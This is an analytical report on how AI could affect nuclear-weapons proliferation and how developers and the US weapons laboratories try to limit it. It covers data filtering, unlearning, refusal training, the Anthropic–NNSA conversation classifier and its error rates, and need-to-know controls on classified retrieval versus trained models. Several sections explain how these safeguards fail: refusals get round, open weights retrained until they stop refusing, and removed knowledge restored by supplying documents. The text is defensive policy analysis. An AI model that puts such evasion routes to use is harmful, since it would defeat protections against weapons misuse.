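The authors conclude that investing in detection can contain the risks from moderate progress in AI. Very fast progress would also call for limits on AI, such as controls on model weights, and for giving states fewer reasons to want a bomb.

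Allison and Herzog offer the model as a way to organise thinking, not as a forecast, and its results depend heavily on some of their choices. At the starting gap of 30 points, their formula gives a detection chance above 99.99 per cent, well over the 90 per cent that inspectors aim for. Even in the mildest scenario, that chance falls to about 14 per cent by year eight. They cite no precedent for such a large drop. They also report that raising the minimum detection chance from 10 to 15 per cent halves the risk when AI progress is explosive. Under their formula, though, that change could only reduce the share of attempts that escape detection from 90 to 85 per cent.

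The model also counts every undetected attempt as a success, although a secret programme can fail for technical reasons. It represents the scarcity of fissile material through the ceiling on P. That ceiling is far above the detection score even after the moonshot, so scarcity slows the builders but never stops them. The model assumes that AI can help a state get past material controls, so its results cannot show that AI will.

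One sceptic, Montgomery, suggests that states may struggle to absorb new technologies into nuclear programmes. In past cases, complicated hardware and weak institutions held programmes back. Allison and Herzog reply that general-purpose AI is already in wide commercial use, so a state probably has people who know how to work with it. Their reply is fair for office work and computer code, but less convincing for an enrichment plant, where knowing how to use a language model is a small part of the job.

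### What developers have tested

There is little direct public evidence about how much AI helps someone seeking a nuclear weapon. OpenAI's *deep research* system card, a safety report from before April 2025, describes two tests of an AI agent that searches the web and carries out research tasks. One consisted of 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering, mostly on topics relevant to preventing the spread of weapons. The other used difficult questions about nuclear and radiological threats (a radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion). These questions drew on unclassified but potentially sensitive expert and tacit knowledge.

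OpenAI concluded that the agent could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon. The company was more worried about biology, where several tests suggested that its models were close to being able to help novices create known threats.

OpenAI used no classified information or Restricted Data in the nuclear tests, so it could not assess some steps in making a weapon. It acknowledged this limit and wrote that a full evaluation would need the Department of Energy. The tests also measured the agent's answers and did not directly measure uplift, which would require comparing people working with the agent against people working without it. The tests covered an early-2025 system, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

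### Why OpenAI changed its risk categories

OpenAI originally tracked nuclear and radiological threats in the same category as chemical and biological ones. In April 2025, its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved them to a separate "research category". For a tracked category, OpenAI sets capability thresholds, tests new frontier models against them, and requires safeguards before it releases a model that crosses one. For a research category, it commits to studying the threat, developing better tests and publishing summaries where feasible. OpenAI plans to respond to nuclear capability by strengthening safeguards in consultation with the US government.

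OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria. The AI capability must be measurable and have a plausible path to causing the harm. The harm must be severe, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be something people could not already cause with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

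OpenAI does not say which criterion nuclear risk fails, but the problem seems to be mainly the difficulty of measuring the risk, and is clearly not severity or speed. The company explains that basic design information is public, while the expertise needed for a working weapon is extensive and classified. Fissile material and specialised equipment are further obstacles, and nobody can fully study weapons development outside a classified setting. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the change, describes tracked categories as areas where OpenAI has mature evaluations, and the company had none for nuclear weapons.

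The physical obstacles are a reason to think the risk is low, but the inability to measure the risk is not evidence that it is low. As a precaution, OpenAI still builds its models to refuse high-risk questions about making weapons and tests whether they do.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, lists nuclear attacks and accidents among its "systemic" risks. This list uses a lower bar for harm, including a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The framework has three tiers of capability for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but the middle tier covers only help with known biological or chemical threats. The top tier covers "novel" threats, with only biological examples given, or the automated production of a biological threat. A model that helped an engineer build an ordinary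 fission weapon would not clearly reach either tier.

In the new document, OpenAI repeats its 2025 explanation almost word for word and adds that it mainly builds safeguards against biological and chemical threats. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The new document therefore formally includes nuclear risk but doesn't add a test for it.

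### What the 2026 system cards cover

The weapons thresholds in Anthropic's 2026 system card for Mythos 5 cover only chemical and biological weapons, and the card's contents list has no nuclear heading. A model reaches the CB-1 threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons of these kinds. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In July 2026 it applied the same two thresholds to another model, Claude Opus 5.

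Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 still had a heading for "chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear" risks. The change of name may matter less than it appears, because the *Claude 4.1 System Card*, from 2025, also used the wider heading, but its contents list shows only biological results under it.

Another of Anthropic's thresholds could cover nuclear work indirectly. It applies to AI that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that include energy and weapons development. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was not close to this threshold, but the evidence came from the company's own AI research, so it shows little about how the model would perform in a weapons programme.

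Anthropic has no nuclear threshold, but a company official told WIRED, for its article *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*, that the NNSA has been testing successive Claude models in a secure environment. OpenAI's newest card, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), opens with the seven points that the company considers most important about the model's safety. The first is about cybersecurity, and none mentions nuclear weapons.

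### Material limits and prudence

The argument that fissile material is the main obstacle to building a bomb is strongest for small groups. It is weaker for the roughly ten states that, by Allison and Herzog's count, know how to make fissile material but have not built weapons. A shortage of designers could seriously hinder these states, and a model that removed that shortage might affect a government's decision to start a weapons program.

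Caution is reasonable even if current chatbots cannot design a bomb. Allison and Herzog stress that AI progress has repeatedly surprised experts, while detection has improved slowly and often after a failure. A developer that underestimates an open-weight model cannot correct the mistake after release. Refusing requests for weapons designs makes sense while the uncertainty lasts, because it hardly affects legitimate users. The same reasoning is a poor basis for burdensome restrictions, because it neglects how likely the harm is, as Judge Warren did in the *Progressive* case.

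Refusals also do little to stop the users who would gain most from design help. A lone user of a hosted chatbot is easy to refuse but has almost no prospect of getting fissile material. A state that has the material gains far more from a design, and it can hire physicists or run an open-weight model privately. Protecting and inspecting fissile material works against both, and against builders who never use AI.

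## Filters, data removal and other limits on what AI models reveal

Developers can limit what a model reveals about nuclear weapons at several stages. They can leave sensitive text out of the training data, remove or isolate knowledge in the trained model, train the model to refuse, monitor conversations, and restrict who gets access. Filtering the data and removing knowledge aim to leave the model without the sensitive information. Refusals, monitoring and access rules leave it in the weights, so anyone who gets past them may still reach it.

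### Leaving material out of training

Data filtering means checking the documents in a training collection and discarding those on a dangerous topic. Modern collections contain at least hundreds of millions of documents, far too many for experts to read, so developers rely on automatic checks that take little computing power.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well filtering training data works for biology that could help someone make a weapon. They had a language model draw up a list of keywords from about 24,000 relevant documents. Any training document with at least two of those keywords could go to a small classifier, which judged the text as a whole. More than 90 per cent of documents passed on the keyword check alone, and the filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training.

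The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. The strictest version left out every document that the keywords caught, about 8 per cent of the main collection and 9 per cent of a smaller set used at the end of training. For a milder version, the team used the classifier to restore harmless documents to the smaller set, which reduced the share removed from it to about 5 per cent.

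To measure what the models knew, the team started with a public multiple-choice test of weapons-related biology. Always choosing the longest answer would score 46 per cent on this test, against 25 per cent for guessing at random. The team therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone, and added a harder version in which the model could not compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. Filtering did not appear to lower their scores in other subjects.

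In a more demanding test, the team tried to put the knowledge back. They trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the missing biology, in 10,000 steps, and the models still showed substantial resistance to relearning it. Other researchers had usually needed only several hundred steps to undo safeguards added after training. Even training on unrelated, harmless text quickly weakened some of those safeguards, but it did not restore the filtered knowledge.

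Filtering a model's training data fails when the model is given the missing information later. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each one, and the filtered models did well. An AI agent that can search the web may therefore find and use what its developer removed. The team argues that such an agent probably gives its user little extra help, because the user could run the same search. This argument is more convincing for finding a fact than for understanding it, since a model can also explain a document that its user cannot follow.

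Filters also misclassify documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98 per cent of hazardous documents only at a setting where 56 per cent of the documents it flags are harmless. A developer who wants to keep more useful science has to let more dangerous text through.

O'Brien's team also tried training models on false biology documents, on the theory that false information would be harder to correct than missing information. This didn't work, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous topics, perhaps because the documents exposed them to more of the subject's vocabulary.

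Neither team tested nuclear knowledge, and a nuclear filter would face problems of its own. Much of the physics behind weapons also appears in courses on reactors and nuclear medicine. A company without access to Restricted Data cannot be sure which public documents matter most. If officials with access drew up a precise list, the list itself could become a secret by compilation, like the bibliography of the Nth Country Experiment. A model trained on ordinary physics might also work out some of the missing information, as the experiment's physicists did, though nobody has shown that a filtered model can.

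Developers also have to decide what a nuclear filter should cover. The Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026) reports on workshops that this industry body held with nuclear security experts in 2025. Asked about civilian nuclear sites, the experts considered theft of weapons-usable material and sabotage of a plant the most serious dangers. They saw getting the material, more than nuclear knowledge, as an attacker's main obstacle. A model could therefore do harm by helping someone plan a theft, even if it explained no weapons physics. Such planning draws on general information about buildings, staff and computer networks, which a developer can hardly remove from a useful model.

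The Forum suggests that the nuclear industry could instead publish less. Civilian operators have long been open about safety and operations, a policy that carried less risk when people had to request documents and piece them together by hand. The Forum also calls the effectiveness of data filtering an open research question. Several large developers have said they filter their training data, but O'Brien's team found that none had given precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked.

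### Removing or isolating what a model has learned

A developer can try to remove dangerous material that a model has already learned. Unlearning methods adjust the trained weights and are meant to make the model do badly on one topic without doing worse on others. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced the biology test that O'Brien's team adapted, describes an early attempt that covered biology and cyber-security. Chemistry was left out because it was unclear whether the safety benefit would justify the damage to the model's general abilities. Nuclear physics might raise the same difficulty.

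Unlearning often hides knowledge without erasing it, and a modest amount of further training can bring it back. An alternative is to choose, before training, which part of the model will hold the dangerous knowledge, then delete that part. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), researchers tried this on a model with 0.7 billion weights, steering what it learned from 20 virology terms into a small set of units. Even after they deleted those units and retrained the model on some virology, its prediction error on weapons-related biology rose by 0.182, compared with 0.032 on general educational text.

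Shilov and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic or in its research fellowship, developed a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking. They divide the model's weights, θ, into a small reserved part and the rest:

θ = {θ_forget, θ_retain}

In ordinary training, the software calculates a gradient for each weight and uses it to adjust the weight so that the model makes fewer errors. When a document is about the dangerous topic, the software sets the gradient for θ_retain to zero, so only the reserved part, θ_forget, learns from it. When a document is clearly about something else, the software switches θ_forget off, so the rest of the model learns to work without it. When the topic is uncertain, the whole model learns from the document. After training, the developer sets θ_forget to zero.

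The advantage over filtering is that sorting errors do less damage. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from dangerous documents that nobody labelled. The team measured this with a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, from which they wanted to remove the Spanish. In one run they left 20 per cent of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens:

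965,000 ÷ 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007, or 0.7 per cent.

With simple filtering, the model would have learned from all 144 million. In models of 8 to 64 million weights, the leaked share fell as the models grew.

For a more realistic test, the team trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and removed biology, which made up 3.7 per cent of the text. They then measured how much biology text the model needed to match one that had never lost the subject.

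| Method | Biology text needed to restore the knowledge |
|---|---|
| Conventional unlearning (a method called RMU) | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million tokens |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 92 million tokens |

*Results from Shilov and colleagues.*

Selective Gradient Masking therefore matched the strictest filter on this measure and kept more knowledge of neighbouring sciences. It needed about 5 or 6 per cent more computing power to reach the same general ability. The team calls the work a proof of concept because the models were thousands of times smaller than leading systems and too weak for a direct test of dangerous skills. The results measure how well a model predicts text, which is an imperfect guide to whether it could help someone. The team also expects the method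 to fail, as filtering does, when a user supplies the missing documents.

### Training a model to refuse

Developers also train models to decline dangerous requests, using examples of requests and acceptable replies. This is inexpensive and needs no change to the original training data, but it mainly affects how the model responds. Shilov and colleagues cite several studies in which determined users got round refusals. Participants in the February 2026 meeting of the Federation of American Scientists thought a wider range of people could misuse AI systems than could misuse fissile material, even with safeguards in place.

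Refusals can also be too broad. A nuclear engineering student needs to ask about chain reactions and enrichment, and a model that refuses every such question becomes much less useful without keeping anything secret.

Some newer methods interfere with a model's internal processing when a dangerous topic comes up. One of these, circuit breaking, scrambles the patterns of activity that such topics normally produce. When O'Brien and colleagues tested it, models resisted answering even when given a passage that contained the answer, which made up for the main weakness of filtering. Filtering and circuit breaking together gave the best results across the team's attacks, but no combination withstood an attacker who could both retrain the model and supply it with documents.

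### The nuclear classifier

A company that runs its own model can also monitor how people use it. The best-documented nuclear example is a classifier that Anthropic built with the NNSA, the US agency responsible for nuclear warheads. The work grew out of "red-teaming", in which specialists try to get a system to misbehave. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), NNSA staff began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet model in April 2024.

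Anthropic reports that after a year of tests in a secure environment, NNSA gave it a list of nuclear risk indicators, which are signs that distinguish conversations about developing weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff were allowed to see, and they used it to build a classifier that sorts conversations in real time, much as a spam filter sorts email.

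NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on synthetic prompts, which are invented messages that imitate what a user might write. Anthropic used examples from NNSA to generate hundreds of these prompts (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*), some concerning and some harmless. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked the scores against the expected labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

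In preliminary testing, the classifier labelled 96.2 per cent of prompts correctly. It caught 94.8 per cent of the prompts about weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones. Anthropic took this to suggest that the classifier would not flag legitimate teaching, medical or research discussions.

Real conversations were harder to classify. Anthropic ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude traffic as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about those events. Hierarchical summarization, a further step that reviews several flagged conversations together, supplied the missing context and correctly identified them as harmless.

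The classifier also flagged deliberately concerning prompts that Anthropic's red-teamers sent as part of their routine work, without knowing that it was running. This is better evidence than the synthetic test, because nobody had written those prompts to suit the classifier. But the testers were trying to sound dangerous, and somebody with a real weapons project might write quite differently. The classifier also checked only part of the traffic, so it could miss some conversations entirely.

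### What the test results can show

The three published percentages are enough to work out the mix of prompts in the test. Let h be the harmless share. The classifier was right about all the harmless prompts and 94.8 per cent of the others, so

h + 0.948 × (1 − h) = 0.962,

which gives h ≈ 0.27. About 27 per cent of the prompts were harmless and 73 per cent were concerning. Because the published figures are rounded, the harmless share could be anywhere from about 25 to 29 per cent.

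If there were 300 prompts, about 81 of them were harmless. The total is an assumption, since FedScoop's "more than 300" may not describe the exact set behind the percentages. Zero errors in 81 attempts is a good result, but it does not establish an error rate of zero. A common rule of thumb divides 3 by the number of attempts to find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence:

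3 ÷ 81 ≈ 0.037, or 3.7 per cent.

A classifier that wrongly flags 3.7 per cent of harmless prompts would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of 81 such prompts.

An error rate of that size matters because concerning conversations are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 out of 10,000 nuclear conversations are concerning (Anthropic has not published a real figure). The classifier would catch about 9.5 of them, whatever its rate of false alarms.

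| Share of harmless conversations flagged | False flags | Correct flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 370 | 9.5 | 2.5% |
| 1% | 100 | 9.5 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9.5 | 49% |

*Worked example for 10,000 nuclear conversations, 10 of them concerning.*

If the false-positive rate were 3.7 per cent, the top of the plausible range, about 39 of every 40 flags would be false. The true rate may be far lower, but showing that it was below 0.1 per cent would require testing about 3,000 harmless prompts without an error. The calculation also assumes that real harmless conversations resemble the harmless test prompts. The Middle East episode shows that some do not, so the true rate could be above 3.7 per cent.

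The detection rate and the false-alarm rate are more useful than the headline accuracy figure. In the same example, a classifier that labelled every conversation harmless would be 99.9 per cent accurate but would miss every harmful one. The company reported a false-alarm rate only for the synthetic test.

How much false flags matter depends on what happens next. If a flag only leads to a second check, a few hundred unnecessary checks are acceptable for finding nine conversations that deserve attention. If every flag blocked the user or went straight to the police, the same classifier would cause hundreds of innocent people to be blocked or reported. Hierarchical summarization is therefore essential to the system, but Anthropic has not published how often that step is itself wrong. If it misclassified a real attempt as a discussion of the news, the system would miss the attempt even though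 the classifier had flagged it.

Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* notes that the classifier also labelled 5.2 per cent of the harmful prompts as benign, which would be about 11 of the 219 concerning prompts in a set of 300. A classifier that misses one attempt in twenty would still deter casual users, who may not want to risk discovery. It offers less protection against patient, well-informed users, who were not included in the test.

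### Testing without secrets

OpenAI's nuclear tests had gaps because the company used no classified information. Experts at the Frontier Model Forum workshops said AI developers in general face the same problem. They said that without realistic information on threats and weaknesses, developers struggle to design good tests or decide what level of capability should count as dangerous.

This is a serious problem for judging whether a model could help design a bomb, because the tester has to know whether the model's answers are right. It is less serious for the classifier, which only has to recognise what a conversation is about. NNSA staff, who know the secrets, chose the indicators and checked the labels, so their knowledge influenced the result without being shared outside the agency.

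NNSA supplied both the indicators and the examples behind the test prompts, so the test mainly shows that the classifier had learned NNSA's idea of a concerning conversation. If the list of indicators left out a warning sign, the prompts probably did too, and the classifier could score well while missing it. NNSA could reduce this problem by having a second group of cleared experts write new prompts without seeing the list, and by publishing only the scores.

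Anthropic offered its approach to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, which it helped found. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. The Forum's January 2026 update mentions classifiers as a safeguard developers could use but does not name a company that has adopted Anthropic's.

### Restricting who gets access

A developer that hosts its model can give some users access to dangerous material and withhold it from others. O'Brien and colleagues suggest training a model without that material and letting trusted users connect it to a separate database that contains it. This would work because a filtered model can still use information in the documents it receives, which is otherwise a weakness of filtering. Shilov and colleagues propose keeping two versions from a single training run, one with the part reserved for dangerous knowledge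 and one without. A vetted laboratory could use the complete version, and everyone else would get the reduced one.

Both arrangements depend on judging people correctly. Checking someone's employer and qualifications does not reveal what they intend to do, and a government seeking a weapon could give its scientists convincing credentials. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* says Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had shut down several potential efforts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons. A check of professional standing alone would not have screened out those users.

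Outsiders can check few of these safeguards. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes its protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, but is redacted to remove details useful to attackers. In August 2026, the US government finalised a voluntary framework for testing new models, under which it asks companies for access up to 30 days before release. CBS News found that the government had not published the framework and did not have to publish the results. The public therefore cannot tell whether the tests cover a model's nuclear safeguards.

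### Why open weights escape these controls

Classifiers, account checks and usage records run on the provider's computers, so they do not cover questions that someone asks a downloaded copy of a model. Someone who steals a hosted model's weights also avoids them.

A model trained to refuse dangerous requests still refuses them after someone downloads its weights, but that person can retrain it until it stops. In *Deep Ignorance*, each attempt to retrain a model on dangerous biology took only about 17 hours on two specialised chips. Larger models need more equipment, though a state with a nuclear programme could easily afford it.

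O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025 that open-weight models tended to be only six to twelve months behind the best closed ones. If that gap persists, controls on a hosted model will work for only that long before people can download a similar model without them, unless the developers of open models take their own precautions. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights is the precaution most likely to survive a release. A developer could filter the training data, or delete the part of the model reserved for that knowledge before publishing the rest. Either would make the model less useful to someone relying only on what it learned in training, but anyone who already had the right documents could still give them to the model.

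## AI systems inside the nuclear weapons laboratories

The three US nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, have begun to use language models on classified material. Public AI models learn mostly from open literature, whereas the laboratories hold actual weapon designs and the results of more than 1,000 nuclear tests. What a disloyal employee or a thief could get from a laboratory's AI system depends largely on whether the designs stay in documents that the model looks up or become part of its weights.

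### What the laboratories have installed

NNSA first brought a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude, into a Top Secret environment to test its safety, and this testing later produced Anthropic's nuclear classifier. Axios reported that Anthropic believed nobody had used a frontier model in such an environment before. The company did not disclose the findings. In October 2024 a White House directive, the *Memorandum on Advancing the United States*, told NNSA to develop ways of testing models for nuclear risks, including tests that use Restricted Data. The tests of Claude are not evidence that it has read a weapon design, because testers who know the secrets can judge a model's answers without showing it any documents.

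OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to put one of its models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer that all three laboratories share. In August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado had moved to a classified network and was running OpenAI's o3 model. The laboratory's planned uses for the machine included studying ageing plutonium and safeguards against biological threats.

Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, based on a visit by the journalist Joshua Keating in January 2026, says that the model can now access some of the most closely guarded American research data on nuclear weapons. Keating infers this from the model's move to the classified network, which may not justify so broad a claim. Officials also showed him a library of magnetic tapes holding nuclear data so sensitive that the laboratory keeps it off any accessible network.

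Terrier, a chatbot on Los Alamos's classified network, is the clearest public example of a language model reading weapons documents. *Fetching for knowledge* (Bartman, 2026) explains that researchers can ask it about weapons design or production and search more than two million documents. Its sources include files from Rocky Flats, the closed Colorado factory that made most of the plutonium cores for US weapons.

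The Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025 to speed up research with AI, is expanding this work. Seven of its first 26 challenges concern nuclear weapons and national security, according to Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*. In one, AI will search old data that include the results of classified weapons tests. Early in 2026, NNSA's weapons office began funding a $10 million trial with Amazon Web Services (AWS), as FedScoop's *NNSA taps AWS for $10M Genesis Mission pilot* reported. On 30 June NNSA (2026) announced a cloud system, also built with AWS, that will run its first Genesis projects. The system is the first cloud with agency-wide authorisation to process Secret Restricted Data.

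Nobody has publicly confirmed training a language model on Restricted Data, but NNSA intends to train models on classified material. Si Hammond, who directs its advanced computing programme, told Sandia Lab News (2025) that the agency would need a lasting ability to train and retrain models with "our classified datasets". The three laboratories have already built a prototype shared model. *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (Carlson, 2026) lists the training data as about 2 billion tokens of scientific papers and the laboratories' own data, which came to about 150 million tokens at Sandia. It does not give the classification of the laboratories' data. Vox describes past test results as "training data for artificial intelligence" but does not identify a model trained on them.

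### Retrieval, training and need-to-know

In a retrieval system, the documents stay in a store outside the model. Software turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a user asks a question, the software converts the question in the same way, finds the passages that match it most closely, and passes their text to the model, which uses it to write an answer. The model's weights do not change, so it keeps nothing from the documents unless the system saves the conversation.

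The alternative is to train the model further on the documents. This stores their content across the model's weights, so the model can use it without opening a file.

This difference matters because access to classified information requires both a clearance, which means the government trusts a person with secrets up to a certain level, and a "need-to-know", which means the person's job requires that particular information. An engineer with a high clearance is still not allowed to read about a weapon she does not work on. The need-to-know rule limits how much any one spy can take.

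Let D be the full set of documents and u the user. Before it searches, a retrieval system can work out the set of documents that this user may see:

D_u = {documents in D for which u has both the clearance and the need-to-know}

If q is the question and θ the model's weights, the two kinds of answer are

retrieval: answer = f(θ, q, passages found in D_u)

training: answer = f(θ_D, q)

where θ_D stands for the weights after training on all of D. Nothing in the training formula depends on u, so everyone who can use the model can draw on everything it has learned. Anyone who copies θ_D takes that knowledge too, whereas a copy of θ contains none of the documents.

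### One question in both systems

Suppose an engineer asks whether a certain glue in a warhead weakens with age, and three old reports discuss it. Report A covers the warhead she works on. Report B covers a different warhead, for which she has no need-to-know, and Report C is classified above her clearance.

With retrieval, the system looks up her permissions when she signs in. It excludes B and C before the search begins, so the model receives only passages from A. Her answer includes a link to A so she can check it. The log records her name, her question and the report the system opened. If she needs B for her work, she can ask its owner for access, and the owner can refuse. The system may also have to hide that B exists, because even a title can reveal something.

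If the laboratory has trained a model on all three reports, the engineer can sign in, ask the same question and get an answer that may combine all three. She never opens a report, so the system has no point at which to check whether she is allowed to read B or C. The laboratory can log the question and the answer, but the log will not reliably show which report the answer came from. It could also run a classifier on the answer, but the classifier would have to detect a secret from B in new wording and determine that this engineer is not allowed to see it.

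| Stage | Retrieval | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Signing in | System can refuse and log the user | System can refuse and log the user |
| Finding information | System can refuse and log each report | No separate step to control |
| Giving the answer | System can filter and log the text and link to its source | System can filter and log the text, but the source is uncertain |
| Withdrawing a report later | Staff delete it or change its permissions | Staff retrain the model without it |
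| Theft of the model alone | Thief gets no reports | Thief gets what the model learned from the reports |

*Where a laboratory can control access in the invented example.*

A retrieval system protects need-to-know only if its permissions are correct. A mislabeled report will reach people who should not see it, and faster than it would on paper. Bartman writes that checking each user's clearance and need-to-know was an obstacle for Terrier that the team has overcome, but he does not explain how.

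The search index also needs protection. Terrier's team uses language models to summarise documents and pick out keywords, which go into a map of how weapons concepts relate. The map connects collections that used to be separate, so anyone who could browse all of it might learn something that no single document contains. This problem is called classification by compilation. A chatbot can also create it by combining documents that a user is allowed to read individually. The answer may then need a higher classification than any of its sources.

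Even a perfectly labelled archive becomes more useful to a spy when it is easy to search. Someone with legitimate access to thousands of old reports used to have to know which ones to request and then read them, but can now ask an AI system for a summary. Logs partly make up for this by recording when an employee asks about subjects far from their job, but a security officer still has to notice those requests among many ordinary ones.

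### Separate models for separate groups

A laboratory that wants to train on secret documents could give each group its own model, trained only on the documents that everyone in the group may read. This restores need-to-know, but the number of models grows quickly. If there are n separate bodies of secret information and employees may have access to any combination of them, covering every combination takes

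2ⁿ − 1 models.

Three bodies of information would require seven models, one for each combination, and ten would require 1,023. Many combinations would have no users, but the laboratory would also have to retrain models as documents changed. It could use fewer models by training each one only on information that all its users may see, but this would exclude much of the information that makes training attractive.

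The shared prototype has a different purpose. In this method, called federated learning, each laboratory trains a copy of the model on its own files and sends the updated weights, but not the files, to be combined with the others. In the simplest version, the combined model is an average:

θ_new = (θ_Sandia + θ_Los Alamos + θ_Livermore) ÷ 3

Each laboratory then receives the new weights and trains them further. Carlson's team has tested this on models of up to 8 billion weights by dividing the scientific papers into three parts, one for each laboratory. Federated training of the 8-billion-weight model took 28 hours, compared with 45 hours for conventional training on all the papers. In August 2026, the team was still working on a federated version with 70 billion weights.

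According to Carlson, the laboratories want more than retrieval. Their datasets are hard to share, which limits any system that has to look up the original documents, and commercial models answer poorly on subjects missing from their training data. The laboratories therefore want to "share the model without sharing the data".

That protects the files better than the information in them. If the model has learned something from a Los Alamos report, a user at Livermore may be able to get it by asking. Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model*, a reprint of Sandia's article, reports that researchers are still working to ensure the model "will not memorize or replicate the shared data but still understand it". This goal makes sense for personal records, where a model can learn a general pattern without repeating anyone's details, but it is less reassuring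 for weapons, because the general principle may be the secret. Restricted Data covers information in any form, so an accurate paraphrase of a secret design is also Restricted Data.

### Protecting the network and the weights

All these access controls fail if someone can go around them and take the files directly. Los Alamos keeps its supercomputers off the internet, but *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that isolated networks can still be attacked. It also warns about the unclassified systems around them, where staff often prepare data and train models with less protection. Isolation does little to stop an employee with access from carrying files out.

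Training makes theft harder to guard against because it compresses what a model learns from many documents into one file. Carlson puts the 70-billion-weight model at about 130 gigabytes, which would fit on a portable drive. A foreign laboratory could query a stolen model for years without leaving any record in the United States, though the model would be an imperfect copy of the archive because models lose detail and invent some of what they write.

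Vox reports that armed guards accompanied the weights of OpenAI's o3 when the company delivered them to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases in May 2025. Those precautions protected a valuable commercial product. If a laboratory later trained such a model on classified files, its copy would also contain government secrets. The laboratory would have to protect that copy as strictly as the most sensitive document used to train it, and could not send it back to the company for repair.

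AI is also getting better at finding weaknesses in computer networks. Blaze News' *Too hot to handle* (2026) relays an Associated Press report that Anthropic's Mythos model found weaknesses in sensitive US government systems during a test. Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing in June that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, citing the head of the National Security Agency. The Associated Press's source, an unnamed official, said only that the model had identified weaknesses. Neither account mentions NNSA. Even the official's narrower claim is a reason not to rely on software permissions alone, particularly if an AI agent already works inside the network. An agent should have no more access than the person it works for, and the most sensitive files are safer on storage it cannot reach, such as the Los Alamos tapes.

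### Why the laboratories want AI

The practical case for AI is strongest for searching old records. Terrier's manager calculated that a person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue eight decades of Los Alamos documents. Jennifer Roos, the project's technical lead, told Bartman that "most of the people who created that information are no longer here". A search tool can recover what they wrote down, but not their tacit knowledge. It doesn't need to be trained on the documents, so the laboratories can use it and keep control of each file.

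The laboratories also want to work faster. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, so the laboratories rely on simulations and smaller experiments to judge whether old warheads still work. Modernising a weapon can take more than a decade. The shared model is meant to shorten that time, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *ASC Federated Models*. NNSA (2026) presented Aires Tide, an experimental flight test vehicle it developed with AI, supercomputers and 3D printing, as an example of what is possible. NNSA credits the combination with cutting time and cost, so the example does not show how much the AI contributed.

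Brandon Williams, the head of NNSA, argues that the government can no longer set the pace in computing. In FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*, he warns that organisations working in silos will fall behind industry. He was talking about buying and using technology, but need-to-know also creates silos, deliberately. NNSA says its new cloud will connect its laboratories and factories while keeping boundaries between them. Whether it can do both depends on permission rules that outsiders cannot inspect.

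### What private companies gain access to

Using a company's model does not necessarily give the company access to the laboratory's data. Sandia has run its own chatbot for sensitive but unclassified work since May 2024. According to AFCEA's *Sandia National Laboratories Develops Generative AI Platform*, the chatbot does not share questions or answers with companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI. On Venado, the model runs on the government's own machine. However, when OpenAI announced the Venado agreement, it said that its researchers with security clearances would review selected uses and advise on safety, as Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reported. They too could see weapons data only if they had a need to know it.

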